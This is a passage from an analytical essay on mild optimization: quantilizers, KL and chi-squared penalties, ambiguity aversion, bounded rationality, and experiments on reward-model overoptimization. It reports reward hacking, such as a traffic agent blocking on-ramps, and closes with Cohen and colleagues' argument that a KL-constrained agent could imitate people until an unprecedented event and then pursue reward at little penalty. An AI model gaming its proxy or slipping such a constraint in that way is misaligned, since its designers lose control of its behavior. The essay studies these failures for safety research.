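An agent can be tempted to switch even without worst-case reasoning. Take the earlier Bayesian agent, which assigned a 10 percent chance to a real adversary and drew from the top 14 actions. Suppose the adversary, if there is one, puts the cost on one of those 14 at random. An agent that draws the action scoring 0.87 then expects 0.71 from it, but would expect 0.84 from the top-scoring action. The cost is already in place, so the agent seems to gain by switching. But it does better if it can't switch,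 because an adversary who foresaw the switch would have put the whole cost on the top action, and the agent would have expected −0.09.

A quantilizer that carries out its draw avoids these problems because it never reconsiders. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, shows why it is hard to justify carrying out the draw by the agent's own preferences. An ambiguity-averse agent might plan to bet on a black ball if a coin lands heads and on a yellow ball if it lands tails. The coin reveals nothing about the balls, so the agent should rank the bets the same way after either result. But to follow the plan willingly, it must prefer black after heads and yellow after tails, or at least be indifferent. Bade proves that if an ambiguity-averse agent always keeps to its plans and never changes its preferences because of an irrelevant coin, it must be an ordinary Bayesian.

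Bade also shows that if an ambiguity-averse agent can flip a coin and keeps to its plans, its choices could always have come from an expected utility maximizer. This fits the quantilizer, since we saw that a Bayesian who believed in a certain set of hidden costs would be happy with any of the top 45 actions. The quantilizer's draw is therefore rational under some prior, but the agent doesn't hold that prior.

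### Whether the cost comes before or after the draw

The idea that a coin can protect against unknown odds goes back to Howard Raiffa, who used it in 1961 to criticize ambiguity aversion. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You bet on the color of a ball drawn from it, choosing red if a fair coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn, you have a 50 percent chance of having bet on it, so your chance of winning is the same as with an urn you know is half red. Raiffa concluded that there is no reason to prefer the known urn. The proof of Taylor's theorem has the same structure, since it fixes the costs first and then averages over the agent's draw.

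Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that this is only one way to evaluate the coin. We can also start with the toss. If it lands heads, you hold a bet on red with unknown odds, and if it lands tails, you hold a bet on black with unknown odds. In neither case has the coin removed the uncertainty. Saito regards both views as legitimate and gives the agent a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for how far it believes that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. With $\mathcal{C}$ as the agent's set of priors, a mixed strategy $p$ is worth

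$$\delta\,\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}_P[V(a)] \;+\; (1-\delta)\sum_a p(a)\,\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P[V(a)]$$

The first term averages over the actions and then takes the worst case, as Raiffa did, while the second takes each action's worst case and then averages. For the traveler's fair coin the two terms are 0.39 and 0.29, so she prefers the coin to the short trip if $\delta$ is above 0.1. For the 0.45-quantilizer they are 0.558 and −9.22, so quantilizing beats doing nothing only if $\delta$ is above about 0.94, which means the agent must be almost completely convinced that its own draw protects it.

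In Calford (2020), *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, a $\delta$ of 1 corresponds to randomizing after the state of the world is settled, and a $\delta$ of 0 to randomizing before. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, shows that agents who keep to their plans are indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves but may strictly prefer some randomizing afterward.

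Many of the hidden costs that worry designers exist before the agent draws at random. The car's owner already has her preferences, so the draw limits how often the agent will violate them, whatever they are. But randomizing gives no protection if a rival sets the cost after seeing the draw. For a Bayesian, it makes no difference whether the cost is set before or after the draw, unless someone or something responds to the draw.

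Even if the cost exists before the draw, that doesn't fully settle whether randomizing is rational for an ambiguity-averse agent. Calford imagines a woman who has forgotten where she agreed to meet her date and randomizes between two possible places. One calls for a cocktail dress and the other for casual clothes. Once she has dressed, she knows where she is going and again faces the full uncertainty about where her date will be. An agent is in the same position after its draw and before the outcome. Its designers are better placed to use Raiffa's reasoning, because they choose the strategy before the draw and don't need to evaluate it again.

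### Giving weight to worse options

Soft rules also face complaints about coherence. One is that they give some probability to options the agent knows are worse. If the scores in the pink-car table were the true utilities, the KL rule with $\beta$ at 10 would get an average utility of 0.935 when 0.9999 was available.

Soft rules are recommended only for agents that don't know the true utilities, but such an agent can still know that one option is worse than another. For example, two shops might offer the same respray with the same paint, with one charging \$50 more. Any hidden harm from the respray would be the same at both shops. If both options fall in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer will sometimes choose the more expensive shop and get nothing for the extra money.

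Taylor's theorem doesn't justify randomizing between two shops that must share their hidden harms. Randomizing helps in her theorem because the adversary can make one action harmful and spare another. When the shops share their harms, it gives no protection, and the best strategy is to always choose the cheaper one. Designers could fix the problem by grouping options that share their hidden harms, having the agent take the best option in each group, and randomizing only between groups. But they would have to know which options share their harms.

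### Splitting and relabeling options

The other complaint is that a soft agent's behavior can depend on how someone lists its options. A maximizer doesn't have this problem, because copying the best option ten times doesn't change which option is best. Suppose a planning program gives a soft agent 100 candidate plans, and the agent picks one of the ten best with equal probability. If nine of those ten are the vault plan in slightly different words, the agent has a 90% chance of locking the car in a vault.

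Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. It arises in a model of choice with the same exponential form as the KL rule. If commuters split evenly between cars and red buses, the model predicts that painting half the buses blue will reduce the share of cars to a third.

Splitting does no harm if the base distribution reflects what people do. Suppose we divide the vault plan, which has a base probability of 1 percent, into ten plans, one for each numbered vault, with a probability of 0.1 percent each. The 0.1-quantilizer still goes to some vault 10 percent of the time. The KL rule's behavior doesn't change either, because the ten small weights add up to the old one. Splitting does harm when designers instead spread the base probability evenly over whatever list of options they happen to have.

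Relabeling can cause the same trouble. Suppose a robot arm can move at any speed from 1 to 10 meters per second. If the designers make every speed equally likely in the base distribution, 56 percent of the movements drawn from it will be faster than 5 meters per second. If they instead make every time to travel one meter equally likely, only 11 percent will be, although the available movements are the same. Bayesians have a similar problem when they give equal probabilities to all the possibilities on a list. But a Bayesian can use evidence to correct the prior, while a soft rule with a fixed base distribution keeps the designers' original choice.

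Even adding a useless option can change what a quantilizer does. Suppose we add "do nothing" to the pink-car example, with a score of zero and half the base probability, and halve the probabilities of the other plans. The top tenth now extends far enough down the list to include the sprayer, which the 0.1-quantilizer never chose before. It now chooses the sprayer half the time, the professional respray 45 percent of the time and the vault 5 percent. The KL rule keeps the relative odds of the original plans the same.

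Whether the quantilizer's change makes sense depends on why the numbers changed. If people respray cars half as often as the designers thought, a respray could have twice the cost with the average still at $k$, so more restraint is reasonable. But the numbers would also change if the designers merely started recording the days when nobody painted anything, and the agent would then become more restrained even though nobody had learned anything about paint.

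The worst-case argument for randomizing has a similar weakness, because a finer list of actions lets Taylor's adversary hide more harm on a single action. If the designers list ten equally common shades of respray as separate actions, the adversary can hide ten times as much harm on one of them. That makes sense only if the shades could differ that much in hidden harm, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they could.

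### What people do when they can randomize

Many people randomize on purpose. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 people make the same choice twenty times on one screen, then paid them for one of the twenty, picked at random. In some questions one bet was better than the other. For example, both bets paid either \$25 or \$5, but one had a 70 percent chance of paying \$25 and the other had a 30 percent chance. Choosing the better bet only 14 times out of 20 would lower the expected payment from \$19 to \$16.60. Nearly 70 percent of people still mixed their answers in at least one such question. Across four kinds of task, 52 percent mixed in all four and 17 percent in none.

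Some of this mixing seems to be a mistake. When another group made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether that choice counted, the share who mixed between a better and a worse bet dropped by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40 percent. The share stayed there when the group went back to the original format. Mixing between a risky bet and a sure payment didn't drop.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested Raiffa's hedge. People could bet on a white ball, with a known 49 percent chance of winning, or on a green or yellow ball from an urn with unknown proportions. Some could also let a coin toss decide between green and yellow after the balls were drawn. That bet had a 50 percent chance of winning, but 37 percent of the people offered it still bet on white.

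Short videos changed these choices. One explained the coin bet in terms of the ball's color, as Raiffa did, and 67 percent of people who saw only that video chose the coin. Another explained it in terms of the result of the toss, and 41 percent of people who saw only that video chose the coin. Among people who saw both, 23 percent still bet on white. When the coin wasn't on offer, bets on white were more common after both videos, at 58 percent compared with 45 percent.

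Other findings suggest that people vary. Calford estimates from earlier experiments that about 30 percent of subjects did not act as if randomizing fully removed ambiguity. In Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, less than 15 percent of observations fit preferences that favor mixtures, while about 75 percent fit stochastic choice, in which people's choices vary by chance. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues found in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) that ambiguity-averse people were more likely to disregard what could no longer happen than to keep to their plans. Such people may well decide not to follow a coin flip once they have seen the result.

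None of this settles whether randomizing is rational, because people can make the same mistake repeatedly and even feel comfortable with it. Kuzmics and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a choice has normative appeal if a person still makes it after careful reflection. But in their experiment, what people chose after reflection depended on which explanation they had heard, and 17 percent of those without the coin option said the videos had made their preferences less clear. Even a stable preference for flipping a coin would justify randomizing only for people who have that preference. The designers of a soft optimizer need to know whether a random draw will lead to better outcomes, which depends on who can predict the agent and when the downsides arise.

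## Limits on computation and memory

The proof that a well-informed Bayesian should simply maximize assumes that working out the best action takes no time or resources. No real agent can compute an exact posterior over everything people might value, or compare every action open to it. Defenders of mild optimization draw three different conclusions from this:

- Search is costly, so an agent should stop before it finds the best option.
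- An agent can only approximate its posterior, so the option it rates highest may not be good.
- Memory is finite, so an agent may do better if it randomizes.

All these limits ease as machines improve, but errors in a proxy may do the most harm when a very capable agent pursues it, so the growth test matters most here.

### Stopping a search early

Suppose an agent is choosing among a huge number of options whose values range evenly from 0 to 1. It has to look at an option to learn its value, and each look costs $c$. The best of $n$ options is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the agent's expected gain from $n$ looks is

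$$\frac{n}{n+1} - cn$$

Each further look adds less than the one before. The gain is largest when $n = 1/\sqrt{c} - 1$.

If $c$ is 0.0001, the agent should look at 99 options and take the best, which is worth 0.99 on average. The agent is maximizing value minus $c$ for each option it looks at, though an onlooker who knew of an option worth 0.9999 might call this mild optimization. Its restraint fades as computing improves and $c$ falls. If $c$ is 0.000001, it should look at 999 options, and the best is worth 0.999 on average.

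The agent can do slightly better if it decides after each look whether to continue. When the best option so far is worth $t$, one more look improves on it by $(1-t)^2/2$ on average. The agent should therefore stop once it finds an option worth at least $1 - \sqrt{2c}$, where $c$ is the value it gives up with each look. This makes it a satisficer in the social scientist Herbert Simon's original sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls such a threshold an aspiration level.

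If the agent's looks are random draws from a base distribution and it sees only proxy scores, it takes the first draw that falls in the best-scoring fraction $q = \sqrt{2c}$. That makes it a quantilizer, so Taylor's theorem limits its expected hidden cost to $k/q$. But the price of computing now sets $q$, whatever the size of the hidden costs. With $k$ at 0.001, the results are:

| Price per look | Average number of looks | Average score minus search costs | Worst-case hidden cost | Guarantee |
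| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 0.986 | 0.07 | 0.915 |
| 0.000001 | 707 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.00000001 | 7,071 | 0.9999 | 7.07 | −6.07 |

Each time computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the worst-case hidden harm grows tenfold, while the score barely improves. Designers who accounted for this harm would instead set $q$ near $\sqrt{2(c+k)}$. The agent would then accept anything in the top 4.5 percent, after about 22 looks, however cheap computing became, and its guarantee would be about 0.955.

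Stopping early because each look carries a penalty therefore passes the derivation test but fails the growth test. The agent even has a reason to remove the limit itself. If the penalty per look fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001, its score after penalties would rise by about 0.013, so it would give up as much as that for faster hardware.

### Deciding how long to think

I. J. Good gave the general principle a name in 1971. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of *type II rationality* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) writes a similar idea as a choice among computations. If $m$ is a computation and $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the expectation it produces, the agent looks for

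$$\max_m \Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_m[V(a)] - \text{cost}(m)\Big]$$

Savage had seen the need for a rule like Type II rationality, which takes the time and effort of calculating into account. His own theory strictly requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Type II rationality lets the person guess. Critics of mild optimization can also accept this rule, because an agent that follows it still maximizes expected utility once everything it spends on the decision is included.

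Developers of AI agents face the same trade-off. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures an agent's effort as a multiple of the minimum the task requires, and counts exhaustive checking on an easy task as irrational because thinking also uses resources. But an agent has a reason to save effort only if its utility function counts that effort. The pink-car system's utility function counts only whether the car is pink, so the system would stop checking the paint only if it had a better use for the computing power, such as guarding the car.

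Type II rationality also seems to lead to a regress. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a method for deciding, and so on without end. Each step takes time. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that tasks such as dividing a limited amount of thinking time among several problems are computationally hard.

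The regress might seem to justify mild optimization, since every agent must at some point act without having optimized its way of deciding. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress, because the agent still has to choose an aspiration level. He also thinks satisficing sets too low a standard. A woman who could get more for her house with no extra delay or risk has no good reason to accept less just because the lower price is satisfactory.

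Thorstad would instead judge each level separately by a maximizing standard. A quick method of choosing a hotel may be the best method available even if it sometimes picks the wrong hotel. At a high enough level, it may be best not to deliberate at all.

The search example suggests why the regress does little harm in practice. With $c$ at 0.0001, an agent that guessed 50 looks, or 200, instead of the ideal 99 would lose only about 0.005, so finding the right number isn't worth more effort than about 50 looks. Deciding how to calculate that number matters even less.

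Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designers choose the agent's program, rather than having the agent optimize each decision. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and that one program or a small group of equivalent programs does better than the rest. That program might stop deliberating early, but limited deliberation gives it no reason to reject the best option it has found.

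### The KL penalty as a price on information

The KL penalty can also stand for the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat the base distribution as what the agent would do without deliberating, and the penalty as the price of changing that behavior. They assume that the cost of singling out an event depends only on its probability $p$, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that rarer events cost more. Probabilities multiply where costs add, so the cost has to be a logarithm:

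$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$$

From this they derive the KL rule, with a large $\beta$ representing an agent that can process information cheaply.

The motivation comes from physics. Squeezing a single gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its container takes energy proportional to $\log(1/p)$. By this measure, moving from the base distribution in the pink-car example to always choosing the vault would require at least $2 \times 10^{-20}$ joules at room temperature. That is far too little to restrain anyone, so a realistic penalty has to be based on how a particular machine works.

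Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect the formula's penalty to search. An agent that draws options at random until it hits a target with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ draws on average, and the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds the same penalty as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase takes ten times as many extra draws.

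The KL rule is a poor way to save computation if every draw takes the same amount. Ortega and colleagues describe a search that draws options from the base distribution and accepts each with a probability that rises with its score. If the agent accepts a plan with probability $e^{\beta(U-1)}$, it reproduces the KL rule exactly. In the pink-car example with $\beta$ at 100, this search takes about 22 draws on average and achieves an average score of 0.990. The 0.1-quantilizer, which here accepts the first plan scoring at least 0.99, takes 10 draws on average and achieves an average score of 0.991.

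A logarithmic penalty does suit some machines. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets the penalty as a limit on how much information an agent can send to the part that carries out its actions. Specifying one of 1,024 equally likely actions takes 10 bits, and specifying one of 2,048 takes only one more. If that channel is what limits the agent, the KL rule is a reasonable response.

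Language models don't have this bottleneck. A model performs the same number of operations to produce each word however far training has moved it from the original model. Its designers choose the KL penalty used in training and could weaken it without better hardware. The information-cost reading therefore passes the derivation test only for agents that really have this bottleneck.

Even for those agents, the reading fails the growth test, because $\beta$ should rise as processing takes fewer resources. Under the adversarial reading of the same penalty, designers should raise $\beta$ only if hidden harms become less of a concern. The readings also differ about the base distribution. The behavior that takes an agent the least processing might be to repeat its last action or press buttons at random, which could be far more dangerous than human behavior.

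### When the agent can only estimate

Limited computing power can make an agent's beliefs approximate, and approximate beliefs can act as a new proxy. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each plan by simulating it many times and averaging the results. A safe plan always yields 0.999. A risky plan usually yields 1 but has a one in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 units, so it is worth about 0.90 on average.

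If the agent simulates one risky plan 50,000 times, there is a 0.7 percent chance that it sees no disaster and prefers the risky plan to the safe one. If it simulates 1,000 risky plans 50,000 times each, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one shows no disasters, and the agent will choose such a plan. The wider search makes the agent's decision worse because its evaluation of each plan hasn't improved.

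A more capable agent can fix this by running more simulations. About 119,000 per plan would bring the risk of a wrong choice back down to 0.7 percent, even with 1,000 risky plans. The agent can also be cautious by treating its simulations as evidence and trusting a clean record less when it comes from a kind of plan that often hides rare disasters. More computing doesn't help if the simulator leaves the disaster out, but then the problem is the agent's wrong model, not a lack of computing power.

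A simple estimate is sometimes better than an elaborate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. His formula was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones. Later work found that when there is little data, formulas that give every factor equal weight often predict better than formulas with fitted weights. An agent with little data may therefore do better with a crude model, but it can still choose the option that this model rates highest.

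Approximation can also make an agent less willing to learn. An agent that knows its posterior is only approximate may not be certain that it will update correctly, and Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can then require it to refuse free information. An agent that refuses information might search less, but it could also ignore a human's objections, so this refusal is not a dependable source of mildness.

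### Randomizing for lack of memory

Icard reports that most researchers believe randomized algorithms can't make a problem feasible if it would otherwise take too much computing time. But he shows that randomness can make up for a lack of memory, even in an agent that can think as long as it likes without penalty.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a simple case in which an absent-minded driver's route has two identical exits. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit, he can't tell which one it is because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

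If he never randomizes, he must do the same thing at both exits. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But if he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. The proof that a mixture never beats its best part doesn't apply, because the driver isn't mixing his two fixed plans. If he tossed a coin once at the start to choose between those plans, he could get at most 1. By randomizing separately at each exit, he can sometimes continue at the first and leave at the second, which neither fixed plan allows.

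Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here. A driver who follows this policy always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he arrives at an exit he should think there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first. If he now recalculates the best probability of continuing, using the same one at both exits, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. The driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

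Icard's main example is a machine that has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time. The machine has only two internal states, one for each guess. Its best strategy without randomness is to start with 99 percent and switch permanently to 90 percent after the first tails. It is then right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because by then either coin will almost certainly have landed tails. If the machine instead has a 3 percent chance of switching back after each heads, it is right at least 77 percent of the time after the first few dozen tosses.

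Icard also extends the stop-sign example to 35 signs, where each stop wears out the car more than the last. A driver who can keep count should stop at 32 signs and drive through three, for an expected loss of 27.1. A driver with no memory would lose 28.1 by always stopping, but only 27.4 by driving through each sign with 10 percent probability.

Even a very capable agent has finite memory and far more data than it can store, so it may always have some use for randomness. But in each of these examples, a little more memory would help more than randomizing does. One bit of memory would let the absent-minded driver continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4.

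This kind of randomness also gives no protection against a bad proxy. The absent-minded driver randomizes so that he can sometimes get the payoff of 4 at the second exit. If that exit is really worth −100, he will still take it two times in nine, and his policy is worth about −21.8. If he couldn't randomize, he would drive past both exits, which would be safer.

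## Experiments on modeled uncertainty and soft constraints

Critics of mild optimization predict that a soft constraint adds nothing for an agent that represents its uncertainty well. For an agent with ideal beliefs, this follows from the proof about posterior means, so no experiment could refute it. If a soft constraint improves a real agent's results, critics can reply that the agent's beliefs were poor. But experiments can show whether the uncertainty estimates designers can now build are good enough to replace soft constraints, and what each approach gives up.

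The most useful experiment would train agents on the same flawed proxy with uncertainty estimates, with a soft constraint, with both, and with neither, then measure the true utility each achieves. Researchers can measure true utility only if they already know the true goal, so they use simulations or substitute a large scoring model for human judgment.

### Early tests

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one task, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In another, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The third is a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that had the best proxy scores.

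The quantilizers beat agents that maximized the proxy in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. Much of their advantage over the maximizers therefore seems to have come from the demonstrations, which the maximizers didn't use.

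Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes the general method of imitating only successful attempts. Exact imitation can't lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the agent starts by choosing between them evenly, one round of imitation closes only 1 percent of the gap to the best policy. Counting every attempt above some score as a success can speed up improvement, but the agent may then get better at passing that threshold instead of at the intended task. A quantilizer that learns from high-scoring demonstrations has the same risk.

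In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against a learned proxy and checked them with a stronger "gold" scoring model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that the proxy score kept rising as the models moved away from their starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Thomas Coste and colleagues came close to the four-way comparison that year, using a similar setup in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several scoring models and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two rules, which treat uncertainty pessimistically, reduced overoptimization. Combining them with a soft constraint, a small KL penalty, prevented it without lowering performance.

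However, a critic of mild optimization would not necessarily recommend the pessimistic rules. Suppose eight of ten scoring models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −3, while all ten give a safer answer 0.5. An agent that thinks each model is equally likely to be right takes the riskier answer, which scores 1 on average. An agent that uses the minimum score takes the safer one. So does an agent that subtracts half the variance from the mean, because the riskier answer then scores −1.

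If pessimism produces a higher average true reward than averaging does, the average must have been too high for answers that the models disagreed about. A better posterior would make the same correction, so this kind of pessimism is a form of caution. A Bayesian method isn't necessarily cautious, though. Hahami and colleagues show that if we derive the KL rule by treating a high score as evidence that an answer is optimal, uncertainty raises an answer's effective score. With $\beta$ at 1, the riskier answer's effective score would be 1.78.

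Ensembles also miss errors that their members share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this keeps ensembles from eliminating reward hacking, though they do reduce it. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a variance of 8 and an individual part with a variance of 1. The average score then has an error variance of at least 8, but an estimate based on the models' disagreement would put each model's error variance at only 1. Such an ensemble is a practical version of a prior that leaves out the truth, since every model in it makes the shared error.

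When designers know about an error, correcting it can work better than restraint. Models trained on human feedback often learn to write longer answers because scoring models give longer answers higher scores. *ODIN* (2024) reports that a stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long, but they also won fewer comparisons because the model stayed closer to its starting point. Subtracting points for length gave a better trade-off, and training the scoring model to separate length from quality worked better still. Critics would expect this result, but both corrections required the designers to know that length was the problem.

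### What a penalty should measure

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare several soft constraints in five environments. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base behavior, and say an agent hacks it if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can move freely, and the cars on the ramps never get onto the highway.

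The usual KL penalty compares the agent's choices in each situation with the base behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should also cover changes in which situations the agent reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent can give slightly less insulin at each step until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behavior more heavily.

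The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The chi-squared column measures how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there.

| Environment | No penalty | Base behavior | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
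| Diabetes care (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every agent without a penalty did worse than the base behavior, and the chi-squared penalty improved on it everywhere. The KL penalty on choices made almost no difference in the pandemic simulation and didn't help in diabetes care.

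The soft constraint greatly limited improvement in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy reward left out the political damage from lockdowns. The chi-squared agent improved only about a tenth as much as an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 86 percent as much in diabetes care.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by checking which setting gave the highest true reward. Designers who could do that would already have much of the information the agent lacks. The results therefore show that a good strength existed in each environment, but not that designers would have found it. None of the agents explicitly modeled uncertainty, so the experiment also can't show whether an agent that did would have done better.

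Modeled uncertainty and soft constraints can be hard to separate, even in principle. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers that the scoring model registers as unusual compared with the original language model's answers. The paper designed this penalty to restrain the language model, but also derives it as a deduction for the scoring model's uncertainty. If such a penalty works, that result alone doesn't show whether the benefit comes from accounting for uncertainty or from the soft constraint.

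### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues compared the chi-squared penalty with their own max-min rule, described earlier, which maximizes the worst-case reward over the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. The rule amounts to a modified chi-squared penalty, so the agent still optimizes mildly, but the mildness follows from a stated set of possible reward functions.

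They tested it in the same five environments, on a scale where the base behavior scores zero:

| Environment | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes care | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
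| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min agent had a better worst case than the chi-squared penalty in every environment, but a lower true reward in three of the five. Its better worst case is unsurprising, since it optimizes for that. The comparison of true rewards is slightly biased toward the chi-squared penalty, because Liu and colleagues chose the max-min agent's settings without using the true reward, while the method for the chi-squared penalty uses it.

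Some of the max-min agent's advantage over the chi-squared agent came from a better-trained neural network. Both methods use such a network to estimate how much more often the agent reaches a situation than the base behavior does. When Liu and colleagues trained the chi-squared agent's network more thoroughly, that agent's true reward in the pandemic simulation rose from −1.04 to 1.18, close to the max-min agent's 1.25. In diabetes care, its true reward rose to 6,300, the same as the max-min agent's.

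These estimates can also be poor enough to reverse what theory predicts. An agent that prepares for a correlation of 0.9 should have the best worst case when the correlation really is 0.9. In the traffic simulation, its worst case was about −9,330, compared with −22 for an agent that had prepared for a correlation of 0.3. The experiment therefore tests both the rules and how well researchers can carry them out.

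Liu and colleagues also built an agent with more specific beliefs. It assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. This agent earned more true reward than the ordinary max-min agent in both environments where they tried it, with 16.46 against 12.70 in traffic and 3.65 against 1.25 in the pandemic simulation.

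They then tested what happened when the true reward depended on a feature the agent had not considered. In traffic, the specific agent's worst case over weighted sums fell from 0.20 to −0.12, while the ordinary max-min agent's stayed at −0.06. In the pandemic simulation, the specific agent's worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17 but remained better than the ordinary agent's −1.11. More detailed beliefs therefore helped in both environments but were more fragile when they omitted a relevant feature.

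Liu and colleagues also included an ensemble of scoring models in the language-model test. The ensemble improved only slightly on the original model's true reward and had a lower expected worst case than the max-min agent. They suggest combining the two approaches by using an ensemble to build a better proxy and then preparing for the errors that remain.

### Worst-case regret

Preparing for the lowest possible reward can make an agent too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead minimizes the agent's greatest possible *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward.

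Suppose an agent can give one of two answers, with scores of 1 and 0.8, and the scores could be wrong by a total of 1. If the agent maximizes its worst-case reward, it gives each answer half the time and ignores the difference in their scores. If it minimizes its worst-case regret, it gives the better-scoring answer 60 percent of the time. The regret-minimizing agent moves toward always giving that answer as the possible error shrinks, and toward choosing evenly as the error grows. Here too, modeling the uncertainty explicitly leads to a soft rule.

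In the paper's main experiment, a language model that minimized worst-case regret reached a peak gold score of 1.43. Two standard training methods reached 1.27 and 1.20, and a model that maximized its worst-case reward reached 0.79. How an agent responds to uncertainty can therefore matter as much as whether it represents uncertainty. But these are peak scores, and designers without access to the gold score wouldn't know when to stop training.

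### When the base distribution is a prediction

The KL rule for language models uses a base distribution that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this can make the penalty unreliable. Suppose people never take some harmful action. A careful predictor can't rule the action out, so it gives it a small probability. An agent can then take the action with the same probability and incur no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from actual human behavior is infinite.

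Unfamiliar situations make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that starts with every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. For every program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that imitates them until some unprecedented event happens and then pursues as much reward as possible.
2. As with the disaster models described earlier, no evidence can favor one program over the other until the event happens.
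3. Once it happens, the agent can start pursuing reward and pay only a one-time KL penalty, which depends on how much longer the second program is.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, the agent's total penalty is at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. Training the predictor on more human data hardly helps. Some simple events are then no longer unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly.

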